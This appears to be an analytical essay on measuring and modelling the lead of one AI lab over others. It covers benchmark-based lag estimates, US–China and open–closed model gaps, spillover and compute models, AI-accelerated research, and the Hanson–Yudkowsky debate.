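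Tax credits would not help much either, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all do much of their research in California. A better source of variation might be a fire or power failure that delays one lab's data centre. If that lab loses three months of experiments and a second lab's progress then slows, even though the second lab's own staff and compute haven't changed, the second lab had probably been learning from the first. Export controls are a larger shock, but they affect many Chinese labs at once and may also change which chips American labs can buy. A researcher would need several unrelated interruptions at different labs and would have to know when each one began, but labs seldom announce this.

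## How long a lead lasts

A researcher can calculate the lag between two developers from test scores and release dates, without knowing how either developer built its models. The result depends heavily on which test the researcher uses and how they match the models. In July 2026, estimates of how far one Chinese model was behind the best American ones ranged from one to eleven months, depending on these choices.

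### Computing a lag

The researcher picks a score, finds when each developer first released a model that reached it, and takes the difference. Suppose Alder and Cedar released these models in 2025:

| Month | Alder's score | Cedar's score |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | |
| April | | 40 |
| May | 60 | |
| August | | 50 |
| November | 75 | |
| December | | 66 |

Alder reached 60 in May and Cedar reached it in December, so the lag at that score is seven months. At a score of 65 the lag is only one month, because Alder went straight from 60 to 75 in November. Comparing Cedar's December model with Alder's next weaker model also gives seven months, and comparing it with Alder's next stronger model gives one month.

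Fitting a straight line to each lab's scores avoids this jump. Alder's line rises 2.5 points a month and passes 65 in July. Cedar's rises 3.25 points a month and reaches 65 in December, so the lag is five months. But if Cedar had just made a breakthrough, its older models would pull the line down and hide the breakthrough.

These lags all measure how long ago Alder was as good as Cedar is now. A forward-looking lag measures how long Cedar will take to reach Alder's current 75. If Cedar's trend continues, it will get there in early March, about four months after Alder, but this forecast could easily be wrong.

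Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a real example. The day after its announcement, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, computed its lag in several ways:

| Index | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Next model above or below | 1.2–1.6 |
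| Artificial Analysis | Fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Next model above or below | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Forward, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |

The choice of index matters more here than the choice between neighbouring models and trends. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. Epoch AI's index jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. It includes hard mathematics, where K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

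Even the Epoch figure is imprecise, because uncertainty about K3's score alone allows a lag of three to seven months. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI had reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, according to the scores Epoch AI published in May.

### Public and private tests

In about May 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. These estimates come from 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. On most of them, the researchers set a mark at every 5 percentage points and measured how long after a closed model first passed each mark an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, so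 each of those gaps lasted 4.3 months. The comparison includes about 110 such gaps.

Few of the benchmarks had results for every important model. A missing model might have reached a given score earlier, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which gaps were credible and overruled it when they thought it was too strict. The comparison also leaves out gaps that no open model has closed yet, which makes it a poor guide to how long today's leaders will stay ahead.

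The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train their models more for public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions may work slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the tests counted as private, which could have made closed models look better than they were. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

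The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, found a similar difference for a single model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on its own tests CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

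CAISI combined the tests with a formula from educational testing. The probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

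Most of that difference comes from a few tests. Both models scored at least 96 percent on all three mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguish them. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A suite of mostly easy tests will therefore show a short lag even if the models differ greatly on hard tasks.

### Open and closed models in 2026

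Government evaluators and Epoch AI kept updating their estimates through the year. The main ones are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and the updates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Each compares open models with the closed frontier:

| Published | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
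|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is the shortest general estimate, partly because it uses a lenient rule. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counts as level unless the data clearly show that it is behind, so noisier data would make the lag look shorter. If the open model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. Under the lenient rule, the average lag from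 January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

CAISI's general estimate fell from 8 months to 6 between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but the later assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. UK AISI's figures are better evidence that the gap narrowed, at least in hacking. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The October 2026 estimate is slightly longer than the summer estimates, but it uses different tests, so it doesn't establish that the gap has widened again.

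### China and the United States

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The average gap is shorter for open models, probably in part because the best open models of 2023 and early 2024 were American.

News reports often express the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

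A percentage lead can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and on some scales it has little meaning. Stanford HAI uses Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent. Arena's scale has no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce that difference to 1.6 percent. The 39-point gap is more informative because, on the usual version of this scale, it means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

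The latest estimates of how many months Chinese models lag disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). By 27 November, after the new chip rule and the delay to GLM-5.5, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

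### The leading labs against one another

The leading American labs are much closer to each other. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, whereas the top four models had spanned about 97 points a year earlier. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that high Arena scores partly reflect adaptation to the site, since companies can test several private versions of a model there.

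Epoch AI's scores from May can be turned into dates. The table shows when each lab first released a model that reached a given score:

| Score | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 11 December 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| 155 | 5 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| 156 | 5 March 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 16 April 2026 |

The longest lag here is 79 days, between Google reaching a score of 153 and Anthropic reaching it. No lab was first every time. The intervals around the scores are several points wide, so the order is uncertain. Still, a lead among these three labs seems to have lasted weeks or a few months, at least for publicly available models.

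### AlphaFold 2 and o1

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2's results at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020 but explained the design only in outline. Outsiders knew that the system used attention on sets of related proteins and predicted the structure in a single network, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. An academic team led by David Baker at the University of Washington built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. Both groups published their papers on 15 July 2021.

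RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but didn't match it. On the contest's proteins, it scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how well the predicted shapes fit the real ones, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2, but it seems to have assumed that the chips ran without their fast matrix units. With those units, the same assumptions give about four times as many operations, more than AlphaFold 2 used. Baker's group had also come second in the contest, so it already knew the problem very well.

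Rivals matched OpenAI's o1 even faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google released its own model four weeks after that. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the method. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, but Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, the lag of more than five months between releases is a very poor measure of how long Anthropic lacked the knowledge.

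Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. This is weak evidence that copying a method takes little compute. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage, so its o1 figure is mostly a guess about GPT-4o. Most of R1's compute also went into its base model, V3. The comparison mainly shows that V3 took less compute to train than GPT-4o, and we can't tell from it how much compute either company used to teach its model to reason.

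### Do gaps open and close in cycles?

SemiAnalysis argues that gaps between open and closed models follow a cycle. A closed lab finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did and catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and test the models of each era on benchmarks from that time. They conclude that the time open models need to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era:

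| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months start from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. The halving is based on three cases and depends on which model counts as the first of its era. GPT-5.2 came out weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. An open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if GPT-5.2 is the starting point, the last drop is from 8.5 months to 6.

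Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current frontier. By the time R1-0528 caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI had released o3 and Google Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results depend on the tests used. SemiAnalysis ranks Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5, but its staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

The broader claim about cycles has more support. On Arena, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. Stanford HAI attributes the wider gap since August 2024 to new closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap reached a similar low point a few months later.

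### What a lag proves

When Cedar matches Alder's result after five months, we can't tell from the lag whether Cedar copied Alder, learned only that the result was possible, or was already working on the same idea. Knowing that a result is possible can save a rival a lot of money even if the method stays secret.

Independent discovery is likely when several labs have the same tools and are working on the same problem. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization, the algorithm it used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. At least part of R1's success therefore came from work DeepSeek had begun before that release. But rumours about OpenAI's reasoning research had circulated since late 2023, and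 o1's results may have convinced DeepSeek to put far more compute into the idea.

An event study could help to separate these explanations. It compares what rivals do before and after a dated piece of news. The most useful cases are those in which a lab shows a result first and explains the method later. Suppose Alder demonstrates a model with much better mathematics in January and publishes the method in July:

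| Explanation | Before January | January to July | After July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals were already working on it | Extra progress in mathematics | Continues at the same pace | Continues at the same pace |
| Rivals learned that it was possible | None | Extra progress begins | No further change |
| Rivals copied the published method | None | None | Extra progress begins |

"Extra" means more than the rival's general rate of improvement. For rival i, skill k and month t, the researcher could estimate

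Y_ikt = a_ik + b_it + Σ_s γ_s D_k,t−s + e_ikt

Here Y is the rival's score, a_ik is its usual level in that skill, and b_it is its general progress across all skills. D equals 1 for the affected skill in the month of the news and 0 otherwise, so γ_s is the extra gain s months after the news, or before it if s is negative. If Birch's scores in other subjects rise by 10 points in the six months after Alder's demonstration and its mathematics score rises by 25, the extra gain is 15 points. If its mathematics score was already outpacing the others by just as much before January, the demonstration probably made little difference.

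Public scores are too infrequent to show how long a lead lasts, because a lab may release only two or three major models a year. Dated records of experiments and compute use would be much better, and a researcher might get them from a lab or a court case. Without such records, the length of a training run gives a rough check on when a rival started. Epoch AI suggests three months as a typical length for a new run, so a rival that matches a large model within weeks of its release had probably started before the release. This check is weaker for reasoning models, because a lab can add reasoning to a model it has already trained.

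News also leaks, which makes the dates less certain. If Birch hires someone from Alder in March, it could copy the method before July, and the table would wrongly suggest that the demonstration was enough. The researcher could compare rivals that hired from Alder with those that didn't, and leave out skills a rival could pick up by training on Alder's outputs. Any estimate would still be rough with only about ten labs and a few suitable events, but looking at many advances would help. If rivals usually work independently, the first lab to announce a method should sometimes not be the first that found it, as seems to have happened with DeepMind and the Chinchilla scaling laws.

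### Unreleased models

Release dates hide part of a lead because labs use their models internally before they sell them. If Alder finishes a model d_A months before releasing it and Cedar finishes one d_C months before, then

true lag = measured lag + d_A − d_C

Suppose Cedar releases its model five months after Alder, but Alder had held its model back for four months and Cedar for one. Cedar's true lag is then eight months.

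Outsiders know some of these delays, including GPT-4's seven months. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before it released Fable 5, a public model of similar ability. scaling01 projects that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement. The lag is about 10 months if counted from February, though the version staff had then may differ from the one Anthropic announced.

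Changes in these delays can also look like changes in the lead. If Alder cuts the wait before release from seven months to two while Cedar's stays the same, Cedar will appear to fall five months further behind, even though the true gap hasn't changed. Labs have released models sooner since GPT-4, so the steady lags of recent years could hide a shrinking lead. When the leader holds back its best model for safety testing or decides to keep it private, rivals instead seem to be catching up because that model isn't in the rankings.

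The lag of open models also overstates how far behind China's companies are, because some of their best models are closed. Alibaba releases many open models but not its best ones, and the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, was closed. Evaluators can sometimes correct for hidden models when a lab gives them early access. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 on building working attacks from known software flaws, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. But labs choose which models to share, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead the leading labs are on a given day.

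## Whether one lab can pull away

Lags between labs have been short in recent years, when people did most AI research and several companies had similar resources. One lab might still leave the others behind if it got far more compute, or if its AI made its researchers much faster. A small calculation helps show how large either change would have to be.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose Alder leads and Cedar follows. Alder makes r_L advances a month, all of the same size, and Cedar makes r_F different ones of its own. A share s of Alder's advances reaches Cedar after a delay of d months, and the rest never does. If the two labs start level, then after t months Alder has r_L t advances. Once the delay has passed, Cedar has r_F t of its own and s r_L (t − d) from Alder. While Alder is ahead, the difference is

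gap = [(1 − s) r_L − r_F] t + s r_L d

The part in square brackets is the monthly change. Alder keeps (1 − s) r_L advances a month to itself, and Cedar has to match that number with its own work. The gap therefore keeps growing only if

s < 1 − r_F / r_L

The last term, s r_L d, counts the advances that are still on their way to Cedar. In this invented example, s is 0.8 and d is five months:

| Situation | Alder's advances a month | Cedar's own | Monthly change in the gap | Gap after two years |
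|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI research tools | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Tools triple Alder's rate only | 3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 19.2 |
| Tools triple both rates | 3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 4.8 |

At first Alder makes one advance a month and 80 percent of its work leaks, so it keeps 0.2 advances a month private. Cedar makes 0.3 a month and catches up after 40 months. If tools triple Alder's rate while the leak share and Cedar's rate stay the same, Alder keeps 0.6 a month private and pulls away. To keep the gap from growing, 90 percent of Alder's work would then have to leak, whereas 70 percent would have been enough before the tools. With 80 percent leaking and Cedar's rate fixed at 0.3, the gap grows once Alder makes more than 1.5 advances a month.

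The same delay also matters more when Alder makes advances faster. A five-month delay keeps 4 advances from Cedar when Alder makes one a month, and 12 when it makes three. If each advance has a compute factor of 1.2, Cedar needs about 2.1 times Alder's compute to make up for 4 missing advances and 8.9 times to make up for 12.

Faster progress widens the capability gap between two equally good labs that don't share anything. Suppose Cedar follows exactly the same path as Alder, three months later. Alder is 19 percent ahead if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that once AI systems do all the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and at an increasing pace. In this example, the capability gap grows that way, but the lag stays at three months.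 Alder would have a lasting advantage only if it used those three months to do something Cedar couldn't undo.

### Two assumptions behind the result

The formula lets Cedar learn from Alder but not Alder from Cedar. If the same share s flows in both directions, then after the delay the gap changes each month by

(1 − s)(r_L − r_F)

This is positive whenever Alder is faster. With the original rates of 1 and 0.3, the gap grows by 0.14 a month instead of shrinking by 0.1. Equal sharing slows the growth of the gap but doesn't stop it. To catch up, Cedar has to learn a larger share of Alder's work than Alder learns of Cedar's, or do better research. A follower can learn the larger share if it keeps its methods secret, but it gives up that advantage if it publishes everything, as DeepSeek often does.

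The formula also assumes that a fifth of Alder's advances never reach Cedar. Over several years that seems unlikely, since Cedar may find some of them independently. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes nearly the opposite assumption in a model of two rival countries: the follower closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap every month by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at speed v and the follower's own research at speed a, the gap settles at

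G* = (v − a) / δ

Gan's baseline sets δ at 10.6 percent a month to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind. If Alder produced 1 advance a month and Cedar 0.3, the gap would settle at about 6.6 advances. If Alder produced 3 a month and Cedar still produced 0.3, the gap would settle at about 25. Alder would then be nearly four times as far ahead in capability, but its lead in time would rise only from 6.6 months to 8.5.

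The two formulas differ on whether a lab can keep valuable advances secret indefinitely or only for a while. Nobody has measured how long such secrets last. The examples in earlier sections, such as OpenAI's reasoning method, suggest delays of months, but they include only advances that outsiders eventually heard about.

### The tenfold compute gap

Compute spreads between labs less easily than published methods do, because each lab has to buy its own data centres. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI considered whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on their models' outputs. These efforts close the gap only if they help the poorer lab more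 than the richer one, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both labs double their efficiency.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs invent faster. Scarcity pushes them to be frugal, and they can risk an unusual training recipe because a failed run costs them less. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some methods, including the transformer, help most in very large training runs. Richer labs can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences. Many of the biggest advances, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

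Richer and poorer labs copy each other, since the richer labs read the poorer labs' papers and hire their staff. Copying also takes time. A lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't save them most of the work of finding out which methods are effective.

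Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms with similar technology do 10 percent more research. It concedes that this isn't directly comparable. The estimate is weak support because it reflects how investors valued ordinary companies and doesn't measure how much compute a lab saves by learning a rival's method.

Distillation is the only approach that clearly favours the poorer lab. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change this. Mertens and colleagues likewise thought that no firm could stay dominant without better access to compute.

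A lab can be at a permanent disadvantage in compute without falling further behind. Suppose every lab's training compute grows fivefold a year and shared methods improve threefold, for a combined 15-fold gain. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach each level about 10 months after the leader. If distillation cut its disadvantage from tenfold to 2.5-fold, the lag would be about four months. Evaluators' general estimates of the lag for open models in 2026 were between four and eight months, so a large compute gap is compatible with a fairly short lag.

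A leader could pull away through compute only if its share kept rising. Epoch AI thinks the gap between China and the United States hasn't changed much but may widen over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy. This argument doesn't apply much to competition among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI unless one of them gets several times as much compute as the others.

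### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A compute advantage becomes more valuable when a lab can use it to run AI agents that do research. With ten times as many chips, a lab can run about ten times as many copies of the same agent. Epoch AI expects this to matter within a few years and warns that it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, an invented American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, and its progress accelerates until it builds superintelligence. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind in late 2025. In early 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters estimated that the real lead among the top American labs was between zero and two months. They had also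 overestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

For this kind of feedback to keep accelerating by itself, each improvement has to produce enough further improvement. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition as a product of three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

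(algorithms from research) × (research from AI capability) × (AI capability from algorithms) > 1

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. The paper estimates that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though that gain has been rising.

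Feedback below the threshold still helps the lab that has it. Nine is 60 percent of 15, so each improvement would lead to another about 60 percent as large. An initial gain of 1 would eventually grow to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 2.5.

The 9 percent figure also gives a rough estimate of how much a lead in AI helps a lab's research. The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year on the index, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). A two-month lead therefore equals 2.5 points, which would make the leader's research about 24 percent more productive than its rival's. A six-month lead would make it about 90 percent more productive. In the first example, the gap began to grow only when Alder sped up by more than 50 percent and Cedar did not change, so a six-month lead would be enough to widen the gap, but a two-month lead would not.

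This calculation assumes that each lab uses only its own AI, and the 9 percent is uncertain. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in an early trial that AI tools made open-source programmers slower. A later METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding speed-up at about 4 times, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. They may be overestimating it, but the speed-up still rose rapidly unless their bias grew over those months.

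If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job only 1.4 times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, estimates that the current speed-up in coding is a factor of 2 and expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. At that pace, the factor would reach 20 in about 21 months. Kokotajlo thinks that at roughly that level, a leading lab would rather give up its human software engineers than its coding AI.

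Experiments may then become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the lab can test only as many as before, much of the extra work is wasted. Attempts to estimate how far a lack of experimental compute can be offset by better researchers have been inconclusive. No public data show how much compute labs use to run AI for research.

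AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one stage ten times as efficient. The run still needs 55 percent of the original compute, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. A lab could therefore pull ahead briefly and then slow down, giving its rivals time to catch up.

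Growth also depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't run away towards infinity at a fixed date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Labs need time to train a new model before they can benefit fully from a new algorithm. When the AI Futures Project added this training time to its forecasts, it predicted somewhat slower acceleration.

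Shorter rounds would also make any leak less useful, because a delay that hardly matters today could leave rivals with obsolete methods. Suppose a lab's methods take six months to reach rivals. The methods would be two generations old on arrival if the lab trains a new generation of AI every three months, and thirteen generations old if it trains one every two weeks.

Money can reinforce a lead too, because a lab with better AI can earn more from customers and buy more chips. RAND, a research organization, modelled competing blocs by their AI technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some cases the blocs converged, while in others a cycle of use and reinvestment made the gap permanent. Labs may find it harder than countries to keep such an advantage, because competing labs can often buy from the same chipmakers and raise money from the same investors.

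### Keeping the best models inside

A lab that sells its best model usually lets competitors benefit from it. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to help build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to help build GPT-8. A competitor could use GPT-8 to build its own equivalent of GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-6 and GPT-7. Whitfill made this argument in an online post and saw no obvious legal or technical way for OpenAI to prevent it. But OpenAI could use its best agents internally and sell weaker ones.

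*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this possibility in a model of whether AI firms could agree to slow down. Each firm's internal models become visible to others only after a delay, and a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This secrecy increases d in the gap formula. If Alder makes three advances a month and holds each back for four more months, the number on their way to Cedar rises from 12 to almost 22. Secrecy probably also reduces s, because Cedar needs access to a model to train on its outputs.

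Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than three months before the company released a public model of similar ability. By the same rough calculation as before, three months' exclusive use would make research about 38 percent more productive. That is a substantial advantage, but a lab that withholds its best model gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips, and it may lose customers to a competitor that releases its own. A lab with enough money, or with a government willing to be its customer, could keep its model private for longer.

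### Why the leading labs may stay close

The leading American labs can do a lot of their own research, so a leader can't pull away from them as easily as it could from Cedar. If the follower makes 0.9 advances a month instead of 0.3, and still learns 80 percent of what the leader finds, the leader has to make more than 4.5 a month to pull away. Spillovers slow the growth of a lead even if the leader learns just as much from the follower. If two labs each make one advance a month and learn 80 percent of what the other finds, making one lab's research 24 percent faster puts it ahead by only about 0.6 advances a year, or two to three weeks' work.

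Gan's model illustrates how similar compute helps a follower catch up. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. The 12 months is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison between the two times is more informative than either time alone.

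Labs can also choose what to work on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their investment between skills such as mathematics and coding, and finds that overall performance converges when developers can quickly improve the skills they are behind in. In its data, the frontier becomes more crowded over time, but developers keep different strengths. General rankings could therefore miss a lead in a particular skill. Stanford HAI found that four American labs were nearly level on Arena in March 2026, but one of them could still have been well ahead in automating AI research.

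Staff moves make such a lead harder to keep. Most of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and they could describe what had worked. Staff moves may matter less as AI takes over more of the research. If thousands of agents run the experiments, each employee will know a smaller part of what the lab has learned, so a rival will gain less from each hire. But the lab will also have a more complete written record, which someone could steal.

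Competitors can use the same AI tools. If Anthropic's account is correct, Alibaba used Claude in its own research on model architecture. This illustrates Whitfill's point, and it also means that the advantage of having better AI is smaller than the calculations for separate labs suggest. In the table's last row, tools triple both labs' rates, and Cedar is still on course to catch up after the same 40 months.

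Spillovers might cause an acceleration that no lab could produce alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats research groups as a network and calculates how much new research each advance produces across the whole network. If the result is above 1, progress accelerates on its own. In one scenario, neither of two leading blocs gets above 1 by itself, but exchanges between them raise the combined figure to 1.15. Two labs would reach that figure if, for example, each advance produced 0.9 further advances at the lab that made it and 0.25 at the other. The paper's numbers are illustrative, but in such a scenario AI could accelerate very quickly without any single lab leaving the rest behind, which would be close to what Hanson expected in 2008.

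### The 2008 debate in hindsight

Some of the debate's side predictions are now easy to judge, and Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on two of them. Hanson admired Cyc, a project that wrote out common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance, and today's leading models do without it. Hanson also thought that computer emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than programmed AI to arrive first.

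Yudkowsky did much worse on hardware. He estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on a 1996 one. Hanson expected AI to advance when computers became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Neural networks were already an old method in 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest. Labs have relied on rapidly growing compute ever since. Cleverer researchers might have needed much less of it, which would help Yudkowsky's case, but that is hard to test.

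The most relevant prediction is whether AI systems can use what other systems have learned. Hanson can point out that designs have converged on the transformer, so an improvement to it can help almost everyone. Cursor built a product on Moonshot's weights, and developers routinely connect a language model to a network that processes images. Yudkowsky can point out that labs still train many of their largest models starting from random weights and throw away the old ones. Averaging the weights of two language models generally works only if they share a starting point and some early training. Models with different origins mostly learn from each other through text.

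Hanson's argument is stronger, mainly because text transfers abilities between models so well. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to other models with 800,000 written examples. But some of the barrier Yudkowsky described does exist, and it protects closed labs, because a rival can collect a model's answers but not whatever the model has learned that doesn't appear in them.

They also disagreed about how many ideas AI would need. Yudkowsky guessed about ten important insights, or even one or two, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements, which fits Hanson's view. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which fits Yudkowsky's. Google published both, so even if a few insights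 mattered most, they didn't give Google a lasting lead.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much AI would need the knowledge that people have built up. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a good architecture could do without such knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without it. Later language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They support Hanson's view more strongly than AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's, because they can do many more things. Much of that writing is available to every lab, which also helps explain why the labs are close together.

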